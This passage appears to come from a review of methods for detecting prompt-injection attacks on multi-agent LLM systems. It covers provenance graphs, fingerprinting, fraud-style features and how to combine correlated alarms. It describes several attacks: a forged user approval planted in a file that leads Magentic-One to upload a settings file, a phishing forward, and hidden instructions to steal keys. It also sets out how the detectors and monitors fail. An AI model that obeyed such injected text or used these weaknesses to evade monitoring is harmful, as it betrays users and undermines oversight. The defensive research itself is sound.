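Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which a single agent encounters hidden instructions in its tools' output. AgentDojo keeps no operating-system records, so AScope had only the agents' messages and tool calls. They compared AScope with AlignmentCheck, a simpler method that judges whether an agent is still serving the user's goal. Both methods received the same evidence and used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

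The comparison covers 645 runs. A run counted as compromised only if AgentDojo's checker found that the attacker had reached the goal, which happened in 288 runs.

| Application | Compromised runs | Caught by each method | AScope's false alarms | AlignmentCheck's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 90 | 89 | 14 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Slack | 97 | 97 | 18 of 29 | 2 of 29 |
| Travel | 15 | 12 | 28 of 144 | 10 of 144 |
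| Workspace | 86 | 86 | 21 of 114 | 18 of 114 |
| Total | 288 | 284 | 81 of 357 | 35 of 357 |

AScope and the simpler AlignmentCheck caught the same 284 of the 288 compromises. AScope's false-positive rate was 22.7%, against 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. The methods disagreed on 46 runs, all of them false alarms by AScope.

The result is evidence against AScope's particular checks when only application records are available. It is not evidence against judging a whole run, because AlignmentCheck also had the whole run. Cai and colleagues suggest that operating-system records would help separate attempted attacks from successful ones. This is plausible because such records can show whether a file left the computer, but AgentDojo cannot test it.

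The term "false alarm" is also rather harsh, because all the runs come from a test in which someone was attacking the agent. The 357 negative runs are failed attacks, which many security teams would want to know about. Since the test had no ordinary runs, AScope's 22.7% false alarm rate doesn't measure how often it would interrupt ordinary work. If the rates carried over to 1,000 runs with 20 successful attacks, AScope would raise about 20 correct alarms and 222 false ones, a precision of 8%. AlignmentCheck's precision would be 17%.

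### Looking for the agent that does not fit

Detectors in the other family start from the communication graph. *BlindGuard* (2025) represents each agent as a node and uses an arrow to show that one agent's response becomes part of another's input. Each agent answers using the user's question and its neighbours' responses, so a false statement can travel along the arrows. A detector tries to find the agent or message responsible.

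*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes tools as well as agents in the graph. Before the system starts work, a language model reads the system's configuration and proposes a list of normal and dangerous paths, which security experts then correct. During a run, SentinelAgent applies existing guard models to the agents and the messages between them, and compares the run's path with the dangerous ones. It produces alerts of different severity instead of a single score.

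If the route matches a dangerous path, SentinelAgent checks the agents and messages on it again with a lower alarm threshold. This can catch weak signs that the first check missed, but the new alarms are not independent of the match that prompted them. If the second check finds nothing, a person decides.

He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent in two case studies. One used an email assistant that sorts incoming mail, summarises important messages and answers some of the rest. An attacker sends it a malicious link in a message posing as a notice from the personnel department and asks it to forward the message, which it does. He and colleagues acknowledge that the attack follows the same route through the agents and tools as an ordinary automatic reply, so the path alone is not enough to reveal it. SentinelAgent had to rely on the text of the message and the choice of recipient.

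The other case study used Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft. A user asks it to open a file and process its contents. The file contains a fake error message claiming that the only way to read the contents is to run them as a program. It also contains a forged conversation in which an agent asks whether the program is safe and the "user" answers yes. The orchestrator tells another agent to run the program, which uploads a settings file from the user's computer to an outside server.

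The forged approval shows why the graph can be more useful than a plain transcript. The fake "yes" may look like any other user message in a transcript, but in a graph built from the actual messages, it appears only in the output of the agent that read the file, and no arrow leads from the user to the orchestrator at that point.

SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies, but He and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. They note that the system depends on the quality of its rules, and that its language model can make mistakes or be manipulated by hostile text. Experts define the dangerous paths in advance, so an attack that follows a new path might go undetected unless the checks on agents and messages catch it.

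Two other detectors from 2025, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, also work on communication between agents. According to Cai and colleagues, G-Safeguard cuts connections that look suspicious in a graph of the agents' utterances, while GUARDIAN tracks how errors spread through a graph that changes over time. Cutting a connection is a response as well as a judgement. It can stop a misled agent from influencing others, but it can also stop useful work if the judgement is wrong.

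Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agents Go Rogue* that most defences for multi-agent systems assume openly malicious text and an explicit graph of interactions. Real agents often work asynchronously, so their steps don't line up in time. Suppose the mail agent is still answering a message from ten minutes ago while the data agent has moved on to another job. A detector that divides the run into rounds may then compare unrelated states.

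### Was the comparison with G-Safeguard fair?

G-Safeguard's F1 on the ten scenarios was only 9.5%, but the task suited it badly. AScope's graph contains files, processes and network addresses as well as agents, whereas G-Safeguard works on the messages agents send one another. If an attack has seven nodes and only four are agents, a method that can name only agents can reach a recall of at most 57%, even if it makes no mistakes.

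This limit may explain some of the low recall, but it does not explain the precision of 6.5%, at which about 14 of every 15 flagged nodes were flagged wrongly. One possible cause is a mismatch in training. *BlindGuard* notes that supervised detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, and a detector trained on one kind of conversation may do badly on another. Cai and colleagues do not explain how they trained G-Safeguard or adapted it to their scenarios.

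The reported figures also appear inconsistent. Finding 13 of 72 nodes would give a recall of 18.1% and finding 14 would give 19.4%, so no whole number of nodes gives the reported 19.1%. The reported precision and recall also imply an F1 of about 9.7%, not 9.5%. Averaging over scenarios or repeated runs could explain both differences, but AScope's own figures come from adding up the nodes of all ten scenarios, so the two rows may not be strictly comparable.

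A company that needs to know which files an attacker touched can reasonably conclude that G-Safeguard is the wrong tool. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether G-Safeguard can find a misled agent. A fairer test would count only agents, train G-Safeguard on similar conversations, and include plain agent conversations that give AScope no extra records to use. AScope's lead might well shrink in such a test, since it did worse than AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo.

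### Predicting how a conversation should develop

Most of these methods look for content or actions that already seem wrong. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-Evolution*, try to raise an alarm earlier. They propose that the pattern of influence among agents can change while every message still reads normally.

The method, published in March 2026, converts each message in every round of a conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It draws a strong arrow from one agent to another when the first agent's message resembles the other's previous message. The arrow is weaker if a reference language model assigns the first agent's text a low probability.

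The method then calculates a curvature for each connection:

κ(i, j) = 1 − W(i, j) / d(i, j)

To calculate W, each agent's influence is represented as one unit of weight spread over the agents it influences. W is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn agent i's spread into agent j's, and d is the distance between i and j themselves. If two agents one step apart influence the same others to the same degree, no weight has to move and the curvature is 1. If the weight has to move three steps on average, the curvature is 1 − 3/1, or −2. High curvature can indicate an echo chamber, in which agents keep repeating the same information. Negative curvature can indicate a bottleneck, where one distorted message may affect every agent beyond it.

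A model trained only on normal runs predicts the next round's messages and curvatures. The anomaly score is the size of its error:

A = sum of squared errors in the messages + λ × sum of errors in the curvatures

The constant λ sets the weight given to the curvatures. An alarm sounds when A leaves its normal range. The connections with the largest curvature errors suggest where the problem began.

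Luo and colleagues tested the method on about 2,000 normal and 2,000 risky runs, nearly all simulated, each with 12 to 15 agents. They compared attacks with failures that involved no attacker, such as those caused by limited memory or delayed replies. Lead time is the number of rounds between the alarm and the first openly harmful message.

| Method | AUC, attacks | AUC, other failures | Lead time, attacks | Lead time, other failures |
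|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Curvature alone | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Graph model without curvature | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Text and curvature combined | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

Close teamwork can also produce high curvature. On harmless stretches of conversation with high curvature, curvature alone had a false-positive rate of 32%, compared with 7% for the combined method, which also uses the text.

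When Luo and colleagues tested the components of their method, removing curvature lowered the AUC the most, from 0.88 to 0.75. Removing the text component lowered it to 0.79, and removing the link between text and curvature lowered it to 0.81. These results support using both kinds of information, and curvature apparently contributes the most. They do not support the paper's conclusion that the link matters most.

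The lead times deserve more caution than the AUC values. The researchers designed the attacks so that the early messages contained nothing openly harmful, which guarantees some delay before a text filter can find a violation. They also discard alarms raised before the attack begins, so a detector that constantly raises alarms could achieve an excellent lead time. The measure is unclear for the failures without an attacker, because it counts back from the first openly harmful message and Luo and colleagues report that these runs had none.

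### Borrowing from fraud detection

Banks have long judged payments by what happened before them, such as a new device followed by several large transfers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply this approach to an agent's interaction history. At every turn, their detector calculates 42 features and feeds them to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees to produce a risk score. Two thresholds on that score determine whether the agent may proceed, is restricted or has its action blocked.

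Some features describe only the current prompt, tool or context. Session features summarise the history, for example by counting retries and denied actions. Trajectory features look for particular developments over several turns:

- a steady rise in the risk of the tools the agent uses
- the share of high-risk tool calls in the last three turns
- a recipient or file that does not appear in normal histories
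- the number of turns between reading sensitive data and sending something outside

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and kept 2,400 for the final test, half of them attacks. Each attack lasts two to four turns. In one type, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails an outsider. In another, it gradually moves from harmless tools to dangerous ones. The fraud-style detector reached an F1 of 0.76, against 0.26 for a classifier that used only the current prompt and outside content. A classifier given the last three turns reached 0.71. By the researchers' measure, the detector stopped 92% of the attacks before they did harm, and each check took 4.6 milliseconds.

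Features that span several turns contributed most. Trajectory features alone gave an F1 of 0.76 and session features alone gave 0.74, while no other group exceeded 0.57. Yu and colleagues single out the trajectory features, but their tests that remove one group at a time give a less clear result. Removing the session features lowers F1 the most, from 0.81 to 0.65, compared with 0.68 when the trajectory features are removed. However, removing the trajectory features most reduces the share of attacks stopped, from 94% to 76%. (The full detector's F1 is 0.81 in this test and 0.76 in the main one, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference.) Both groups use the history, so either result supports looking beyond the current turn.

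The test was bound to favour trajectory features somewhat, because Yu and colleagues spread each attack over several turns and several of the features correspond directly to the kinds of attack they generated. For instance, the gap between a sensitive read and an outside message is almost a description of the first type. Real attackers who know about the detector could try to evade it by adding harmless turns or choosing a recipient the agent has written to before.

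The detector also works on a single interaction history, not on handoffs. In the phishing example, the data agent retrieves the addresses and the mail agent sends the messages. Each agent's history contains only half of the pattern, so the number of turns between the two events would be undefined in both. A company could calculate this number from a joined record, but it would first have to decide what counts as a turn when several agents work at once. It would also need new reference data, because retrieving sensitive data and then sending messages is routine for a team with both a data agent and a mail agent.

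## Can attacks be linked when no record connects the agents?

The methods described so far follow something that passed between agents or between the steps of one agent. An attacker can avoid creating those connections by approaching each agent separately. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose programming agent reads a code review containing a hidden instruction to steal a private login key. Minutes later, another team's customer-support agent receives a reworded version of the instruction, and a data-analysis agent receives a third version. No agent influenced another, so a provenance graph would show three separate pieces.

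A defender can still check whether the three cases are similar enough to suggest one attacker. If they are, the company is probably facing a campaign, which is a set of attacks by the same attacker, and should search its other agents for more attacks. But unrelated attackers can use the same trick. Treating them as one attacker would create a false link, which is a connection drawn between events that have no common attacker and did not influence one another.

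### How A2FV compares two sessions

The July 2026 study by Park and colleagues defines the problem by five conditions:

- The same outside attacker is behind every session in a campaign.
- The attacker plants each instruction separately, and the company's systems carry none of them from one session to another.
- The agents share no messages, plans, memory or traces.
- The sessions happen at different times, with unrelated work in between.
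- All traffic passes through a shared proxy, a gateway that records prompts, tool calls, outcomes and times but not what happens inside the models.

These conditions fit a company whose teams run separate agents behind one gateway. A2FV, the method proposed for this case, calculates three fingerprints for each session. The tool-use fingerprint counts sequences of up to three tool calls, including whether each call succeeded, and records what the agent tried after a failure. The timing fingerprint covers session length, the gaps between calls and the amount of data returned. The style fingerprint counts sequences of three to five characters in the prompt, which capture punctuation, word endings and habitual phrases.

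A2FV compares fingerprints by cosine similarity, which for counts is 1 if two sessions have the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. It then adds the results:

score = 0.6 × tool-use similarity + 0 × timing similarity + 0.4 × style similarity

In an invented example, one session reads two files and sends one message, and another reads one file and sends two messages. If we count only single calls, their fingerprints are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the cosine similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. If the prompts have a style similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.60. In a second invented example, an employee asks an agent for the same sales report in two months. With a tool-use similarity of 0.95 and a style similarity of 0.6, this harmless pair scores 0.81. A high score therefore means that two sessions are alike, but other evidence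 is needed to establish that either was an attack.

Park and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations in steps of 0.1 on labelled sessions and keeping the one whose clusters best matched the true campaigns. Timing received a weight of zero, so A2FV records it but does not use it in the score.

### A test with 2,000 synthetic sessions

No public benchmark met all five conditions, so the researchers built one, called SCD-v1. Of its 2,000 synthetic sessions, 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks and 15% belong to campaigns. The 300 campaign sessions come from 24 simulated attackers, each assigned a type of attack, a writing style, timing and preferred tools.

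The AUC here is the chance that two sessions from the same campaign score higher than two sessions from different campaigns.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Tool use and style, equally weighted | 0.825 |
| A2FV | 0.818 |
| Tool use alone | 0.784 |
| Style alone | 0.707 |
| Timing alone | 0.562 |
| Best method using guardrail scores | 0.522 |
| Best LLM judge | 0.506 |
| MAScope, adapted in a pilot | 0.500 |

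A2FV did much better than guessing, but its weighting of tool use and style did not measurably help. Equal weights gave a slightly higher AUC, well within A2FV's 95% confidence interval of 0.797 to 0.837. Most of the performance came from tool use alone.

The large lead over the last three methods is less informative, because all three were unlikely to do well on this test. The guardrail method treats two sessions as similar if a guardrail gave them similar attack scores, so it counts two unrelated attacks that both score 0.9 as a perfect match. MAScope, the earlier version of AScope, needs recorded connections between agents, which the test excludes by definition.

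The LLM judges saw the sessions in 40 batches of 50. If the batches were random, two sessions from the same campaign had a 2.5% chance of landing in the same batch. Even a perfect judge would then reach an AUC of only about 0.51 if it could link sessions only within a batch, so the low scores do not show that the models are bad at recognising campaigns. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may do better than A2FV when all the sessions fit into one request. However, in a small test with one family of models, *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that even a judge given the whole log lost about half its recall when attacks were visible only across sessions.

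### Does the score recognise the attacker or the writing style?

Each simulated attacker in SCD-v1 had an assigned style, so a method could link an attacker's sessions by recognising the style alone. To test this, Park and colleagues generated 120 new sessions in which every attacker used two styles and several attackers shared each style. In the hardest comparison, they checked whether two sessions by one attacker in different styles scored higher than two sessions by different attackers in the same style. They ran this comparison twice, using a different language model to generate the sessions each time.

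| Fingerprint | Main test | Shared styles, Qwen | Shared styles, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use alone | 0.784 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| Style alone | 0.707 | 0.271 | 0.197 |
| A2FV | 0.818 | 0.599 | 0.572 |

Style alone did worse than guessing because it matched the wrong pairs, and including it made A2FV do worse than tool use alone. This comparison is deliberately hard. Over all pairs of attack sessions in the new set, A2FV's AUC was 0.747. But the hard case could easily occur in practice, because two criminals who write their prompts with the same chatbot may share a style, and one criminal who changes chatbots may look like two people.

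Tool use worked better, and the close agreement between the two runs makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model. In the Qwen run, the AUC for tool use still varied from 0.454 to 0.873 across the twelve attackers, one of whom was below 0.5. SCD-v1 assigns tool preferences to its attackers, which may also have improved the result. A real attacker who plants text in a code review has less control over tool use, because the agent chooses which tools to call.

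Another test compared only campaigns that used the same type of attack. A2FV's AUC was 0.599, coincidentally the same as in the Qwen test. Park and colleagues conclude that the type of attack alone doesn't explain the main result, which is fair because 0.599 is still above chance (0.5). But the fall from 0.818 suggests that much of A2FV's success came from distinguishing types of attack. Two unrelated attackers who copied the same published attack might therefore look like one campaign.

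The researchers also ran A2FV on traces from real agent software in controlled settings. The AUC was 0.704 on 48 runs of OpenClaw and 0.663 on 120 runs of LangGraph. The ranking of the fingerprints reversed on LangGraph, where style alone reached 0.774 and tool use alone only 0.564. A company therefore can't assume that the weights chosen on SCD-v1 will suit its own agents.

Simple disguises lowered the AUC only slightly in the main test, from 0.816 to 0.807. Stronger disguises lowered it to 0.680 in earlier internal runs, according to an appendix, but Park and colleagues chose to publish smaller drops that others could reproduce. They did not test attackers who can see A2FV's scores and adapt to them.

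### How many of the links would be wrong?

The AUC figures for SCD-v1 come from comparing campaign sessions only with one another. In daily use, harmless sessions and isolated attacks would also be present. The 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, of which only 1,728 are real links, or fewer than one in 1,000. When A2FV ranked all the pairs, two of its top 20 and five of its top 100 were real links, so an analyst checking all 100 would have investigated 95 false ones.

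Some of A2FV's errors came from clustering sessions from harmless teams, since people who do the same job with the same tools tend to produce similar sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its clusters matched the true campaigns at 0.44 for campaign sessions alone and 0.27 for all sessions.

Park and colleagues therefore advise companies to use A2FV to rank cases for analysts and not to block anything automatically. Another detector should first remove sessions that show no sign of an attack. A perfect filter on SCD-v1 would leave the 600 attack sessions, which form 179,700 pairs. The share of pairs that are real links would then rise from 0.09% to about 1%. The analyst should see which fingerprint produced each link, and a link based on style alone shouldn't lead to escalation.

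The filter also reduces a privacy problem. A style fingerprint of every session would record the writing habits of ordinary employees, so Park and colleagues recommend restricting access to the fingerprints and deleting harmless ones first.

### Collecting more evidence before making a link

One pair of sessions contains little evidence, and pooling several can help. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a model trained to decide whether two conversations came from the same chatbot, meaning the same language model with the same hidden instructions. On instructions it had not seen in training, the model's AUC was 0.77 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 when it combined 50 conversations per chatbot. Its AUC was 0.87 on real conversations with suspected scammers, after the researchers removed near-identical messages and replaced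 personal names.

This success with style is consistent with the A2FV result, because a chatbot with fixed instructions can show its habits throughout a long conversation, whereas a hidden instruction may be a single sentence. Pooling also requires knowing in advance which 50 conversations belong together, for instance because they came from one account. In a campaign of separate injections, the investigator is still trying to find out which ones belong together. Even a correct match identifies the chatbot but not its owner, because several criminals could be using the same purchased instructions.

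An alternative is to group requests by purpose. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, consider a customer who splits a harmful job across many accounts so that each request looks harmless to the provider. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and adds the request to the cluster closest to it in meaning. If the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form an attack.

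In simulated traffic, this monitor caught such attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately, with almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage narrowed as harmless traffic increased. The monitor uses the cluster only to select what the language model will read, so a coincidental similarity alone does not lead to an accusation. The monitor can still make a false link if the language model mistakes several people's ordinary work for parts of one attack.

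### Sharing fingerprints between services

All these methods need one party that can see all the sessions. Privacy rules often prevent this, even between two services run by the same company. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a way for services to compare suspicious prompts without showing them to one another. The Microsoft researchers' system works as follows:

1. A service flags a prompt as a possible injection and replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders.
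2. A language model converts the remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The service keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for positive and 0 otherwise. For example, (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, −0.7) becomes 1010.
4. It flips some of the bits at random and sends the result to the other services.
5. Each recipient compares this fingerprint with those in its own logs and counts the bits that differ. If the number is below a threshold, it treats the two prompts as related. It reports back only how many matches it found.

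Each bit stays unchanged with probability e^α / (e^α + 1), where a smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, about 12% of the bits flip, or roughly 92 in a 768-bit fingerprint. At this setting, BinaryShield matched reworded attacks with an F1 of 0.94, versus 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. In a log of 100,000 entries, it ranked the right match first in 79.2% of searches and among the top five in 92.9%. Without the privacy steps, the figures were 85.3% and 96.5%.

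Stronger privacy quickly makes the search less useful. At α = 1, the right match came first in only 44% of searches of a 50,000-entry log. The mathematical guarantee applies to each bit separately, so it is much weaker for a whole 768-bit fingerprint. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

The F1 test was easier than daily use would be. Half the pairs were an attack and a language model's rewording of it, and the other half were two unrelated harmless prompts. The test did not include pairs of different attacks with similar wording, or pairs of an attack and a harmless question about it, which are the most likely to cause false links. All the prompts were in English, and the threshold may not suit other collections.

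BinaryShield is meant for separate services within one organisation, and Gill and colleagues mention industry-wide sharing only as a future possibility. Different companies would have to agree on the same language model and settings before they could compare fingerprints. They would also have to treat a match as evidence about the prompt rather than its sender, since anyone can copy a published injection. A company that finds the prompt in its own logs could still check what its agent did next.

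## What do several alarms add up to when one agent copies another?

When agents pass work to one another, one hidden instruction can set off alarms at several points in the chain. Suppose a company places five checks on the phishing chain: on the incoming email, the planning agent's plan, its request to the data agent, its message to the mail agent, and the outgoing mail. If the planning agent copies the attacker's sentence into everything it writes, all five checks scan the same sentence. The analyst sees five alarms, but they may amount to only one piece of evidence.

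### Five checks on one chain

In this invented example, each of five checks catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. The checks are independent if, once we know whether a run contains an attack, the result of one check does not help predict the others. We can then multiply their probabilities. The probability that all five miss an attack is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so at least one fires in 99.8% of attacks. The probability that none flags a harmless run is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so at least one fires in 22.6% of harmless runs.

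At the other extreme, the five checks always agree. They then behave like a single check, and the rates stay at 70% and 5%.

| | Attacks, independent checks | Harmless runs, independent checks | Attacks, checks always agree | Harmless runs, checks always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alarm | 99.8% | 22.6% | 70% | 5% |
| All five alarms | 17% | 0.00003% | 70% | 5% |

The 17% (0.7⁵) is the chance that all five checks fire during an attack, not the chance of catching the attack at all. It matters only if the company waits for all five alarms before acting. If the checks are independent, that policy would miss five attacks in six but almost never stop a harmless run. Acting on any single alarm would catch nearly every attack but also stop more than a fifth of harmless runs.

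A longer chain is more likely to set off a false alarm. If each of 50 steps had an independent check of this quality, 92% of harmless runs would set off at least one alarm.

### How likely is an attack after five alarms?

Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack. Among a million runs, a single check flags 700 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless runs. Only 700 of its 50,650 alarms are for real attacks, so a run with one alarm has about a 1.4% chance of containing an attack.

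Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that extends to several alarms:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the alarm in an attack divided by its probability in a harmless run, here 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. The odds of an attack are 1 to 999 before the alarm, so they are 14 to 999 after it, a probability of 14/1,013, or about 1.4%.

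If five alarms are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 14⁵, or 537,824. The odds of an attack become about 538 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If one copied sentence set off all five, their joint likelihood ratio is still 14 (0.70 / 0.05), and the probability of an attack is still 1.4%. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would be almost certain of an attack when about 71 of every 72 such cases were harmless.

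Most real chains are somewhere in between. Suppose that in a certain share of runs, whether attacks or harmless, all five checks read the same copied text and give the same result, and that in the other runs the checks are independent.

| Share of runs with copying | Probability of an attack after five alarms |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 1.4% |

Copying in even 1% of runs removes most of the apparent certainty. Five independent checks would all flag a harmless run only once in 3.2 million runs. With copying in 1% of runs, this happens about once in 2,000, so nearly all the harmless runs with five alarms involve copying. An analyst therefore needs very strong reasons to believe the checks are independent before relying on the 99.8%.

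Silent checks are evidence against an attack. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32. If the checks are independent, one alarm and four silent checks together have a ratio of 14 × 0.32⁴, or about 0.14, which lowers the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.014%. The 1.4% figure applies only if the other four checks do not exist or nobody has looked at them.

One alarm is weak evidence here mainly because attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this base-rate effect to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. A detector that flags 70% of those 20 and one in 100,000 of the others would be right in about 58% of its alarms. Flagging all 20 would raise that only to about two thirds, so the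 false-alarm rate is what limits the detector. Axelsson also expected staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly wrong.

Combining checks could achieve such a low rate if their mistakes are independent. Two such checks that each flag 0.3% of harmless records would both flag the same one about once in 110,000 records. If they make the same mistakes, the joint rate stays near 0.3%, about 330 times as high.

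### What makes alarms occur together?

In their survey, Yang and colleagues warn that agreement among agents can overstate the evidence and list a loss of independence among the main risks of multi-agent systems. They trace it to secret collusion and to ordinary causes such as a shared model, prompt, document search or poisoned source. It can be hard to tell the two apart from the outside. For the five checks on the phishing chain, the ordinary causes take four forms:

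- Copied content: the planning agent repeats a sentence, and every later check reads it.
- Shared context: all the agents receive the same background document, and a strange phrase in it makes each of them look suspicious.
- Shared model: separate checks run on the same language model and misjudge the same texts.
- Shared monitor: one guardrail service examines all five points, so a bad update to it affects every result.

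Each cause can also make all five checks miss the same attack. Five silent checks are then weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

An agent can also copy the position of the text it reads without copying the wording. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured this in *ValueFlow* for values such as national security. They showed an agent the answers of five others, some of which they had pushed towards one extreme, and had a language model score every answer from 0 to 10 for its support of the value. When the average score of the answers it read rose by one point, the agent's own score rose by between 0.32 points (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.61 points (Gemma3-27B) on average.

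The same study found that varied answers influenced the agent more than near-identical ones with roughly the same average score, so a reworded claim may influence the next agent more than an exact copy. It also found that a shift spread furthest when it started at a central agent, and weakened when the affected agent also received input from many unaffected ones.

When Liu and colleagues tested a writing chain of planner, drafter and reviser, a slant put only in the planner's instructions reached the end almost undiminished. If each handoff had passed on 0.6 of the shift, only about a third would have remained after two handoffs. The slant probably persisted because a drafter is meant to carry out the plan, whereas an agent that reads five opinions can weigh them. The phishing chain is more like the writing chain than the five-opinion case. However, the writing test covered only two values,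 and the whole study measures what agents express, not how often their alarms coincide.

Repetition can also make a false claim more convincing to the agents themselves. In the preprint *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. It reports that false claims had an epidemic-style reproduction number of 1.08, just above 1, the level at which a claim keeps spreading. Checking claims against outside sources, trusting unreliable agents less and isolating some of them lowered the number to 0.81. An analyst who asks several agents in one chain whether a run looks suspicious could have the same problem, because the later agents may have read the earlier verdicts.

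### Do different models make different mistakes?

A company might try to restore independence by running each check on a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models' mistakes differ, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

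| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and designs differed. Replacing weak checks with better ones may therefore make their errors more alike. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

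Kim and colleagues also had one model grade other models' answers. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A guardrail built on the same model as the agent it watches could approve the agent's mistakes for the same reason.

These models are old, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports an extreme case in which 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set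 of more than 12,000. On one of those questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

None of these percentages carries over directly to alarms. A check that answers yes or no can be wrong in only one way on a given run, so two checks that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure for alarms is how often two checks are wrong about the same run. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) explains that some questions are hard for every model, so the models' accuracy falls together and they would be wrong together more often than by chance. For example, five checks on five different models could all flag a genuine staff survey that looks like phishing. The leaderboard results give good reason to doubt that different models make independent checks, but a company has to measure the overlap in errors on its own runs.

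### Five ways to combine dependent alarms

The methods in the table differ mainly in how much the company has to know about how the alarms depend on one another. Two of them need checks that produce scores. A p-value is the probability that a harmless run would score at least as high as the run being checked. An e-value is a score of zero or more whose average over harmless runs is at most 1.

| Method | Calculation | Assumption | Main cost |
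|---|---|---|---|
| Count each origin once | Multiply one likelihood ratio per origin | The records link every alarm to its origin, and the origins are independent | Loses any extra information in later reports |
| Take the strongest alarm | Smallest p-value × number of checks | Each p-value is correct by itself | One check has to be very sure |
| Average the e-values | (e₁ + … + e_K) / K | Each e-value is correct by itself | Independent alarms do not reinforce one another |
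| Covariance intersection | 1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂ | Each estimate states its own uncertainty correctly | Estimates that really are independent gain too little precision |
| Learn the joint distribution | Share of attacks with this pattern of alarms / share of harmless runs with it | Future runs resemble the labelled ones | Needs very many labelled runs |

Researchers have tested counting by origin on language models, and some detectors for agents already learn from labelled runs. The other three methods come from statistics and multi-sensor tracking, and the works cited for them here do not test them on LLM agents.

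### Counting each origin once

Suppose three of the five alarms trace back to the hostile email and the other two to an unusual login to the staff database. Counting each origin once gives a likelihood ratio of 14 × 14, or 196, and a 16% probability of an attack. This method requires tracing content back to its origin, because the wording of the alarms is a poor guide to where they came from.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that uses only the reports can always tell copies from independent confirmation. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Bara counts a report as a copy if it adds no information about the truth to the reports already collected, even if its wording or argument differs.

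Bara tested the problem with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read synthetic documents and reported estimates. A simple method combined the reports as if they were independent and gave a range for the true value. With one report, the range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same source, this fell to 26.3% because the range was far too narrow. The problem disappeared when 16 reports came from 16 separate sources.

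Another test examined software that groups reports by similarity and counts the groups. Changing only the presentation of the reports changed the count by 1.4 groups on average. A fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method for merging similar reasoning before combining several agents' answers. This may be a sensible way to choose an answer, but applied to alarms, it could merge two independent sightings of an attack or count a reworded copy as a second sighting.

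Reports from one origin can still add something. If two agents read the same long email, one may notice a detail that the other missed. When all the reports are equally precise and their errors follow a normal distribution, k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

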